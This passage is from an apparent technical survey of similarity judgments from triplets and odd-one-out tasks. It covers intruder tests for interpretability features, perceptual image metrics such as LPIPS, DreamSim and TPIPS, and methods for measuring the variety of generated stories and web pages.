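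Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, judged the same features, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.85. The human scores were mostly higher, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to notice. On 40 features, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. These figures are rough because each person saw only three to five trials per feature for this comparison. The human judges also knew how the test worked, and people without that experience might find fewer intruders. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found only 27 percent of intruders, so the choice of model matters too.

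Paulo and Belrose also used the task to test whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. All five texts activated the feature, but one did so either more strongly or more weakly than the others. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among strong ones up to 51 percent of the time, but a strong example among weak ones only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong example showed the feature's meaning most clearly, so the model chose one of the weak ones as the intruder.

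### Groups that are recognizable for a trivial reason

A judge may find the intruder by using a much simpler pattern than the one researchers are looking for. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the test to Boltz-1, a model that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given four stretches of protein that activated a feature and one that didn't, with some amino acids highlighted. Across 5,640 trials on 141 features, it found the intruder 34.3 percent of the time. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted scored 36.3 percent. Claude was right at least half the time on 17 features, and the rule was also right at least half the time on 16 of them.

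A feature that responds to one amino acid is still interpretable, but finding its intruders doesn't show that a judge understands anything about protein structure. Suppose a feature responds to the amino acid histidine only where it binds zinc. A judge can find an intruder with a different amino acid highlighted without knowing about zinc, but has to notice the surroundings to find one with a histidine that doesn't bind zinc. Jedryszek and Crook recommend matched intruders of this kind. Their instructions had told Claude to start with the identity of the amino acids, which may have encouraged it to rely on identity alone. They also had no human judges for comparison.

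The test can also miss meaningful features. One feature scored only 42 percent, below the cutoff of 50, but separate records of where proteins bind zinc confirmed that it was associated with zinc binding. The setup can affect scores even more. On 20 control features that each responded to a known amino acid, Claude's accuracy was 97 percent when the researchers allowed answers of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), but only 17 percent, low enough to make the features seem meaningless, when they allowed 16.

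## Judging generated images by triplets

Programs that generate or edit images often have to match a target. For example, a program that removes blur should recover the original photograph, and one that replaces the sky should leave the street below unchanged. To score thousands of such outputs, developers need a formula, or metric, for how similar two images look to people. Since 2018, researchers have fitted such metrics to triplet judgments. A metric from 2026 also takes a named aspect as input, such as color or pose, and scores two images on that aspect alone.

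### From pixels to LPIPS and DreamSim

The simplest metric subtracts one image from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences and averages them. Suppose an image has stripes one pixel wide, with black as 0 and white as 100. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 100, so the average squared difference is 10,000. Blurring them into an even gray of 50 changes every pixel by only 50, which gives 2,500. By this measure the gray rectangle is much closer to the original, although the shifted stripes look almost the same as the original.

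Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 anchored judgments for *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Online workers saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and chose which of two altered versions was more similar to it. Some versions had added blur or noise, and others came from real image-processing programs. The patches were small so that workers would compare fine detail rather than what the picture showed. The task included attention checks with obvious answers, and about 90 percent of workers got at least 14 of 15 right.

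The resulting metric, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), runs both patches through a vision network and compares the network's internal activity:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (y_lp − y⁰_lp)‖².

Here y_lp and y⁰_lp are the vectors that layer l produces for the two patches at position p, scaled to unit length, and N_l is the number of positions. ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. In the standard version, training adjusts only the weights w_l, so that the distances predict which patch people chose.

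Most of the improvement came from the networks rather than from fitting weights to the judgments. Before any fitting, three image classifiers matched 67.0 to 68.9 percent of answers, compared with about 63 percent for pixel differences and two older formulas. Fitting the weights added 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the outputs of real programs.

Small patches contain little information about layout or pose, so *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) generated 100,000 triplets of whole images, using the same short prompt for all three images in a triplet. Workers again gave anchored judgments. In the attention checks, one option was identical to the reference, and the researchers discarded every answer from the roughly 20 percent of workers who failed any check.

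Fu and colleagues wanted quick, automatic judgments that everyone shares, so they collected votes in ten rounds and dropped a triplet once people disagreed about it. The 20,019 remaining triplets, which average seven unanimous votes each, form the NIGHTS dataset.

DreamSim combines the representations of three vision networks and measures distance as 1 minus their cosine similarity. For each triplet, training minimizes

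max(0, 0.05 − (d_other − d_chosen)),

where d_chosen is the distance from the reference to the image people chose. If the two distances are 0.32 and 0.30, the loss is 0.03. Once the chosen image is closer by 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

The trained metric matched 96.2 percent of new NIGHTS answers, compared with 90.8 percent for the same networks before training and 70.7 percent for LPIPS. Training also improved the match with the LPIPS patches but reduced the match with THINGS. Fu and colleagues suggest that people making automatic judgments attend to appearance more than to category. The choice of images could also explain the result, since all three images in a NIGHTS triplet show the same category, so a metric trained on them can't learn how people compare images from different categories.

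In another task, reported in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), a low DreamSim distance predicted that people would judge a generated scene to be the same as the original, but pixel-level similarity did not predict their judgments.

### A million votes on named aspects

DreamSim gives each pair of images a single distance, but similarity depends on context, as Tversky argued. Zhang and colleagues had illustrated the problem by asking whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. The answer depends on whether one compares color or shape.

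In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) stated in each question which kind of similarity to judge. They collected 1,044,495 votes on 24,342 triplets of generated images. Triplets had about 10.6 questions on average, one about overall similarity and the others each about a single aspect, such as pose, lighting or background.

The triplets had to be challenging but possible to judge. Among randomly chosen photographs, one image often stands out in every respect, or all three differ too much to compare. Images generated from the same prompt tend to vary too little. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model write three versions of each prompt that differed in five to seven ways. In each of these ways, two versions matched and the third differed, and each version had to be the odd one out at least once.

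Their instructions to the language model include this example of a golden retriever in a park:

| Aspect | First image | Second image | Third image | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Lying down | Sitting | Sitting | First |
| Grass | Tall | Short | Short | First |
| Lighting | Sunny | Overcast | Sunny | Second |
| Camera angle | Eye level | Low | Eye level | Second |
| Trees | Green | Green | Orange | Third |
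| Background focus | Sharp | Sharp | Blurred | Third |

A metric that ignores the aspect picks the same image every time, so it can be right on only two of these six questions.

Image generators don't always follow their prompts, so the plan could not serve as an answer key. Another model, GPT-5.2, examined the finished images, removed aspects that did not visibly vary, and added others that did. Five workers then judged each triplet by dragging each aspect's name onto the image that stood out in that aspect, or into a "can't tell" bin.

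Wang and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" votes and removed any question for which three or more of the five workers chose that option. Their main text says this removal rule applied to the whole dataset, but their appendix limits it to the test set. The vote counts fit the appendix, since test questions kept an average of 4.7 votes and training questions kept 4.0, so the model was tested on clearer questions than it was trained on.

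### Turning odd-one-out votes into a score for two images

A vote concerns three images, but a developer usually wants to compare two. The new metric, TPIPS (text-prompted image perceptual similarity), connects the two tasks through the standard choice rule. The similarity of two images on the named aspect is the score for the third image being the odd one out. The rule first divides every similarity by a temperature of 0.05, so small differences can produce confident predictions. For each question, training minimizes

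−Σ_k y_k log P(k is odd),

where y_k is the share of votes for image k and P is the probability from the choice rule.

Suppose four of five workers choose the second retriever as the odd one out in lighting, and the fifth chooses the third. The model assigns a similarity of 0.80 to the first and third images, 0.73 to the first and second, and 0.60 to the second and third. The choice rule gives the second image a probability of 0.79, the third 0.19 and the first 0.01. The loss is 0.52, close to the minimum of 0.50 for these votes. As in AligNet, the loss would rise if the model gave the second image too high a probability. Training therefore uses the dissenting vote, whereas the NIGHTS triplets have only unanimous votes.

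TPIPS is a further-trained version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a model that represents images and text. One variant represents each image separately for a given aspect. Developers can store these representations to search large collections, but they need a separate index for each aspect. Another variant, which is slightly more accurate, processes two images together. By design, swapping the images doesn't change the score, and an image's similarity to itself is 1.

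### Agreement with people

Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's choice matches a randomly selected vote on the same question. They compared TPIPS with older metrics and with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two general models since superseded. The general models either rated each pair of images from 0 to 10 or picked the odd one out of all three.

| Method | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
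| Guessing | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4, rating pairs | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4, seeing all three images | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, rating pairs | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, seeing all three images | 62.0% |
| TPIPS, images processed separately | 64.1% |
| TPIPS, images processed together | 64.7% |

TPIPS leads Gemini by 6.3 points when both compare pairs, but by only 2.7 when Gemini sees all three images, as people did. TPIPS also had the advantage of training on similar triplets. On the question about overall similarity, the version that processes images separately scored 66.5 percent and DreamSim 65.1, so nearly all of that version's lead over DreamSim comes from questions about single aspects.

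The researchers compare these scores with a "human consensus" of 67.5 percent. For each question they compute

y₁² + y₂² + y₃²,

the probability that two votes drawn from the recorded ones agree. The same vote can be drawn twice, and it always agrees with itself. With 4.7 votes per question, this happens in about 21 percent of draws. Correcting for it lowers the agreement between two different people to about 59 percent. The formula that Zhang and colleagues used for their human score has the same problem, and the correction lowers that score from 73.9 to about 67 percent.

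TPIPS therefore agrees with a person's vote more often than another person does. A model can do this by predicting the most popular answer. The consensus is not a noise ceiling, so the 2.8-point gap between it and TPIPS doesn't show how much improvement is possible.

Training on more votes of the same kind would probably add little. In the version that processes images separately, agreement was 62.8 percent with a fifth of the training data and stopped rising at about three fifths. Some errors occur because the model fails to isolate the aspect it is asked to compare. For example, when the aspect is the number of objects, it rates two ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other objects.

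### A test on 17 other programs

TPIPS might have learned only the peculiarities of the image generator that made its training triplets. To check, Wang and colleagues collected anchored judgments of outputs from 17 other programs across four tasks. Each question again named an aspect. The edited photographs came from *GEditBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for image editing. The table shows agreement with votes on 4,771 questions, where guessing would score 50 percent. TPIPS processed the images together.

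| Task | Programs | LPIPS | DreamSim | GPT-5.4, seeing all three | TPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing photographs | 7 | 62.2% | 63.7% | 69.4% | 72.5% |
| Combining a portrait with a new background | 3 | 69.4% | 67.0% | 78.6% | 75.6% |
| Showing a scene from a new viewpoint | 3 | 96.9% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Making a 3D object from one image | 4 | 65.9% | 75.8% | 78.5% | 81.2% |
| All questions | 17 | 69.5% | 72.9% | 77.9% | 79.3% |

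The improvement over older metrics holds for unfamiliar programs, but not for every task. LPIPS does as well as the others on new viewpoints, perhaps because one output is usually closer to the reference in every respect. GPT-5.4 is better at judging combined portraits and backgrounds, and it comes within 1.4 points of TPIPS overall. The human consensus on this test is about 89 percent, ten points above TPIPS.

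### What happens when researchers remove disputed questions

DreamSim matched 96.2 percent of answers in NIGHTS, where every vote was unanimous. When Wang and colleagues tested it on the LPIPS patches, which include disputed questions, it matched 68.3 percent. The images also differ, but removing disputed questions can by itself produce a gap this large.

Suppose that people split 95 to 5 on half of a set of triplets and 60 to 40 on the other half. A metric that always picks the popular answer on the first half and guesses on the second matches 72.5 percent of individual votes. If we keep only the triplets on which seven voters all agree, about 70 percent of the first half remains but only 3 percent of the second. The same metric now matches 98 percent of the remaining votes, because the filter removed most of the triplets on which it guesses.

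Unanimous votes don't prove that everyone would agree. If one person in five would choose the other image, seven votes will be unanimous 21 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested how filtering affected their own data by keeping only questions where the top answer had a minimum share of the votes. As they raised this threshold, agreement rose for every metric, but the ranking of the metrics stayed the same. Filtering may therefore matter little for choosing between these metrics, but scores from differently filtered datasets cannot be compared directly.

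They also removed tied questions from their second test. Without ties, the consensus formula gives 70 percent even if four people answer by flipping coins. For edited photographs, they removed triplets in which the same output won on every aspect. This leaves the cases where knowing the aspect matters most, so TPIPS's lead over LPIPS and DreamSim might be smaller on a random sample of edits.

The "can't tell" rule is a milder filter than requiring unanimity. It removes questions on which most people see no clear answer but keeps those on which they confidently disagree. Such disagreements may reflect lasting differences between people. Si (*Is Complexity the Problem?*, 2026) reanalyzed an earlier set of judgments about which of two images was closer to a reference. The pooled answers did not fit a model in which each choice depends only on how far apart the two images are on a single similarity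 scale. This could be because some images are harder to compare than others or because people rank them differently.

Suppose a third of people rank three altered images A, B, C from closest to farthest, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds will choose A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A. The pooled answers form a cycle, although each person is consistent. Si found that differences between people explained the image data better than differences in difficulty. If this holds for other datasets, removing disputed triplets discards both noise and information about how people differ.

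### Why closeness is not quality

An image can be very close to its reference and still be a failure. If someone asks an editing program to replace the background of a portrait with a modern office and it returns the photograph unchanged, every metric of closeness gives the result a perfect score. Wang and colleagues found that when one edit won on every aspect, it was usually because the program had barely changed the photograph.

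Scoring aspects separately helps, because a good edit should change the background but keep the person's face similar to the original. But a low background similarity score doesn't show that the new background is an office, or that the result looks real. *Consistent-Inversion* (2026), which presents an editing method, therefore reports closeness to the source and fit to the written request separately. For *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025), people judged which edit followed the instruction better while preserving the original's details and, separately, which looked better and more realistic.

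Closeness to a reference image can also be a useful but incomplete measure of a generated image. *What Comes Next?* (2026) tested systems that continue an illustrated story, using DreamSim to compare each generated picture with the one on the real next page. Across 32 system configurations, DreamSim distance correlated at −0.91 with the image scores from three judges, so systems whose pictures were closer to the real ones tended to score better. But the distance doesn't directly measure whether a picture continues the story, and a picture far from the one in the book might continue it just as well.

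## Measuring the variety of generated stories and designs

A language model can write good stories that are nearly all the same, so variety has to be measured across a collection. The image metrics in the previous section score how similar two outputs are. Measuring variety requires going from the similarity of pairs to the spread of a whole group. Researchers have recently tried to do this with triplets of stories and with odd-one-out choices among web pages.

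### Stories written to the same prompt

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared human stories with stories from ten language models. They took 44 writing prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with two human stories for each. Each human story had 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes. The two writers for each prompt had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither was likely to have borrowed from the other. Each model wrote two stories for each prompt. The models ranged from leading systems of early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to three versions of the small open model OLMo 3 7B, saved at different stages of training.

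In each anchored judgment, annotators chose which of two candidate stories was closer in narrative to a reference story. All three stories answered the same prompt. The guidelines defined narrative as theme, course of events and outcome, and excluded style, setting, names and length. One annotator from India and one from Nigeria judged each of 100 triplets, which included stories from six of the models.

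| Reference | Candidates | Triplets | Agreement | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human and model | 11 | 100% | Model, 72.7% |
| Human | Two models | 11 | 72.7% | – |
| Model | Human and same model | 7 | 100% | Same model, 100% |
| Model | Human and another model | 28 | 89.3% | Other model, 91.1% |
| Model | Same model and another model | 18 | 88.9% | Same model, 88.9% |
| Model | Two other models | 25 | 76.0% | – |

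The annotators agreed on 86 of the 100 triplets. Two people flipping coins would agree on half, so the agreement corrected for guessing is (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.72. Agreement was lowest when both candidates came from models that had not written the reference. If models write similar stories, two such candidates should be about equally close to the reference, making it hard to choose between them.

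### A harder set of triplets

People agree much less on other stories. The format came from *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), a competition for programs that judge narrative similarity. Twelve annotators compared Wikipedia plot summaries of four to eight sentences. Two annotators agreed on 831 of 1,237 triplets, or 67 percent, and Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.33.

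The organizers had deliberately made the task hard by keeping only triplets on which two language models disagreed. Thennal D K and Hatzel used no such filter, and many of their triplets contrasted a human story with a model's. The higher agreement in their study therefore doesn't mean that people generally agree about narrative similarity.

Annotators in the competition agreed even less about their reasons. They marked whether theme, events or outcome had contributed to each choice, and alpha for these marks was between 0.05 and 0.11. Alpha was low partly because they marked theme 98.6 percent of the time, which left little variation.

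After a third annotator settled some of the disputed triplets, 1,039 had a final label. Hatzel and colleagues estimated that a single annotator finds the right answer 78 percent of the time and that at most 89 percent of the final labels are right. If errors are independent, a new annotator would match the labels only 0.78 × 0.89 + 0.22 × 0.11 = 72 percent of the time. The best program matched 78 percent of them, so by this calculation it did better than a person. Hatzel and colleagues describe it as roughly on par with an annotator, but that compares the program's agreement with the labels to an annotator's agreement with the supposed right answers. The 72 percent figure also assumes that every triplet has a right answer, which the organizers themselves doubt.

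### From closeness to variety

Triplets can't directly compare pairs with no item in common, so showing that two model stories are closer than two human ones takes two kinds of triplet. Let M and M′ be stories from two models, H and H′ stories by two people, and d the distance between two narratives. With a model story as the reference, annotators usually chose another model's story over a human one, so

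d(M, M′) < d(M, H).

With a human story as the reference, they usually chose the model's story over the other human one, so

d(H, M) < d(H, H′).

If distance is the same in both directions, then d(M, M′) < d(H, H′), so the two model stories are more alike than the two human ones.

The first inequality alone doesn't show that model stories are less varied than human ones. If models wrote only about grief and people only about revenge, model stories would be closer to each other than to human ones even if both groups were equally varied. But then a human reference would also be closer to the other human story than to the model story, and the second inequality would fail.

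Model stories can be less varied than human stories and still be closer to each human story than the human stories are to each other. For example, if the human stories are at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) on a map and the model stories are at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), the model stories are 1 apart, the human stories are 6 apart, and every human story is about 3 from every model story. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret their results for the leading models in a similar way, as evidence that the models produce an average story that is fairly close to everyone's.

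The second inequality has weaker support than the first because only 11 of the human-judged triplets test it. Annotators chose the model's story in eight of them, and coin flips would have an 11 percent chance of giving eight or more. Both inequalities also hold for most triplets, not all, so the conclusion is likely but not certain.

### Automatic judges

Judging every combination by hand would have taken one person about 3,500 hours, at about four minutes per triplet. Thennal D K and Hatzel therefore tried three automatic methods. In the first, GPT-5 judged each triplet directly. In the second, GPT-5 summarized each story's theme, events and outcome, and the researchers compared numerical representations of the summaries by cosine similarity. The third used a small model trained on GPT-5's judgments. The methods matched the annotators' answers 81, 82 and 77 percent of the time, respectively.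 No method could score above 93 percent, because the two annotators disagreed on 14 triplets, and any answer to those matches exactly one of them.

The researchers used the summaries for the full comparison. Each of the 968 stories served as the reference for all 55 pairs of sources, giving 53,240 triplets. When a model wrote the reference, a human candidate won 9.2 to 16.8 percent of the time, depending on the model. When a person wrote it, the other human story won 30.8 percent of the time. This human self-similarity figure comes from 880 triplets instead of 11, so it greatly strengthens the evidence for the second inequality, provided the automatic judge can be trusted.

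The agreement figures are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because a judge that only recognized machine-written text could match the annotators about as often as the small trained model did. A rule could ignore the plots and use only the authorship of each story. It would pick the candidate written by the same model as the reference, if there is one, otherwise pick a model's story over a human's, and guess when neither applies. Based on the numbers in the table, this rule would match the annotators 74.5 percent of the time. The trained model did only slightly better overall, and its scores were identical to the rule's on all three kinds of triplet with one human candidate.

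The summaries are more convincing. When the reference and both candidates came from three different models, the rule could do no better than chance, but the summaries matched the annotators 80 percent of the time. The summaries also leave out most of the writing style, whereas GPT-5's instructions for judging triplets directly included comparing style and setting, which the human guidelines excluded. Since all three methods depend on GPT-5, their agreement adds little evidence.

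### Scores that depend on the pool

Every triplet has one winner and one loser, so the winning rates for any reference source average 50 percent across the pool, and one source can score higher only if others score lower. The researchers also had GPT-5 judge three smaller pools and kept only the judgments it was most confident about. Human self-similarity was 6.8 percent in a pool with the four leading models, 21.6 percent with mid-sized open models, and 50.0 percent with the three versions of OLMo 3 7B. The human stories were the same each time, so the figure depends on how close the models' stories are to human ones as well as on how varied the human stories are.

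A model's self-similarity is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a pool consists of people and three identical models. A model's second story is always judged closer to its first than a human story is, but it is judged closer than a story from each of the other two models only half the time. The model's self-similarity is therefore (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 67 percent, however repetitive it is. The earliest version of OLMo 3 7B scored 66.7 percent in its pool, the lowest of any model. That could mean that its stories vary more, or that the other two versions generate much the same stories.

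Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, measured spread without relying on a pool. They computed the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the representations of stories written to the same Reddit prompt. The average was 0.297 for human stories, compared with 0.125 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.124 for Gemma 2 9B, two small models from 2024. This supports the conclusion from the triplets, although such distances also reflect style.

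Both studies compare many human authors with single models, and one person's stories might also resemble each other. The finding that stories by different models were also closer to each other than to human stories partly weakens this objection. It is unclear whether the result extends to longer fiction, because a 250-word reply has room for about one turn of events. All three stories in a triplet also started from the same idea. When the researchers drew the three stories from different prompts, the pattern was weaker, and human candidates won up to 31.9 percent of the time against model references.

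### Asking for more variety

Thennal D K and Hatzel also tested two common remedies, measuring similarity with the small trained model. First, they showed each model all the earlier stories from its pool and asked for a story as different from them as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories remained much closer to each other than to human stories.

The request could have had a large effect and still produced this result. If the model stories on the map above moved from 1 apart to 2 apart, their spread would double. They would still be closer to each other than to any human story, so every triplet would have the same answer as before. The answers would change only once the model stories were about as far from each other as from the human ones.

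As a second remedy, the researchers raised the temperature for the three versions of OLMo 3 7B. The version trained only on example responses became less repetitive, with self-similarity falling from 99.2 to 76.9 percent as temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The two versions with further training hardly changed.

Training for variety seems more promising. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded Llama for varying the genre, tone, style and names in its stories. The average distance rose from 0.125 to 0.226, closing more than half of the gap to human stories.

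### Rating a whole set

A more direct approach is to show people several outputs together and ask how varied they are. Each set then gets its own score, and adding another system to the comparison doesn't change it.

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether people can judge how varied a set of texts is. Workers wrote five responses with different content to the same text, then reworded one of those responses five times to make a second set. Other workers rated the variety of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. For story endings, the best cutoff on the average rating separated the two kinds of set with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 77 percent for a count of distinct phrases. For replies to online comments, the figures were 81 and 67 percent.

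The study also compared rating a whole set with rating the similarity of every pair in it. Set ratings correlated more strongly with the temperature of the model that wrote the responses (0.81, against 0.74 for pair ratings) and cost a third as much. But counts of distinct phrases correlated even more strongly with temperature, at 0.89, so Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes wording rather than content. The comparison therefore doesn't show which kind of rating is better for judging content.

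Poor writing also lowers people's ratings of variety. Tevet and Berant noticed this in a pilot and told later raters to ignore quality. This effect may explain a result from Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, who had three people rate sets of five stories. Stories from one rival training method had the widest spread on the automatic measure (0.236), but nearly all were incomplete. The raters scored their variety at only 2.95 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the new method's stories.

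People can also judge variety by comparing two sets. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) showed five people 70 pairs of four-sentence sets and asked which set in each pair was more varied. Fleiss' kappa was 0.45, so if people chose each side about equally often, two of them agreed on roughly 72 percent of pairs. GPT-4o matched a person's choice 80.6 percent of the time, more often than another person would, perhaps because it tends to give the majority answer. But when asked directly which set was more varied, GPT-4o chose the second one 87 percent of the time, so the researchers had it score each set separately.

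Raters seem to agree more when they are told what should vary. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), raters compared the variety of two sets of images on a named attribute, and Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.8 in every case.

### Removing the most unusual web page

*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) used odd-one-out choices to test a method for making generated designs more varied. A language model first lists the features in which existing web pages differ. The method then randomly selects a combination of these features, with probabilities based on how often they occur together, and instructs a page generator to use it.

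For each of 100 requests, the researchers mixed ten pages made with this method and ten made without it. They gave GPT-5-mini screenshots of the tops of all 20 pages and asked it to pick the one whose design was most unlike the rest. They removed that page, shuffled the others, and repeated the question until ten pages were left. They ran this procedure four times per request. If the two kinds of page were equally distinctive, each should account for half of the removals.

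The table shows the results for two page generators and two collections of existing pages. It also gives the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of clearly different designs in a set. Ten identical pages would score 1, and ten pages with nothing in common would score 10. The Vendi scores in the table come from a vision network's representations of the pages.

| Generator | Source of features | Removals from the new method | Vendi score without it | Vendi score with it |
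|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | WebSight | 95.1% | 2.45 | 4.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | Design2Code | 97.7% | 2.45 | 3.46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | WebSight | 75.6% | 3.15 | 4.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Design2Code | 80.7% | 3.15 | 3.24 |

Which collection works better depends on the measure. For both generators, Design2Code leads to more removals but a lower Vendi score. With Kimi K2.6, Design2Code hardly raises the Vendi score, yet its pages make up four fifths of the removals. This may be partly because the Vendi scores also cover the lower parts of each page.

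The procedure can also produce such a gap. Suppose the pool contains ten identical red pages and ten identical blue ones. At first, every page is equally unusual. Once the judge removes a red page, each remaining red page differs from 10 of the 18 others, while each blue page differs from only 9. The red pages are now more unusual, and each removal makes them more so, so the judge keeps removing red pages until all ten are gone. If the judge started with a red page 80 percent of the time, red pages would make up 80 percent of all removals, although neither group has any variety. A high share can therefore mean that the new pages differ from the ordinary ones rather than from each other.

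The researchers also reported each page's average place in the order of removal, counting every surviving page as 20th. This average adds little, because the averages for the two kinds of page always sum to 25.5. They note that neither number measures quality.

No person judged any of the pages in this test. The four repetitions measure whether GPT-5-mini is consistent, but not whether people would notice the same differences or find them important. GPT-5-mini had also listed the features of the WebSight pages, so the test may favor pages that vary in ways this model detects. And people might not welcome variety that comes from a page being ugly, just as raters gave little credit to varied but unfinished stories.

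Automatic judges may still be good enough for comparing whole systems. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that language models' ratings correlate highly with people's for ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly for individual stories. It is unknown whether this holds for web design, but testing it would not be expensive. Thennal D K and Hatzel paid $1.30 per judgment, or about $260 for all 200, and judging three screenshots should take less time than reading three stories.
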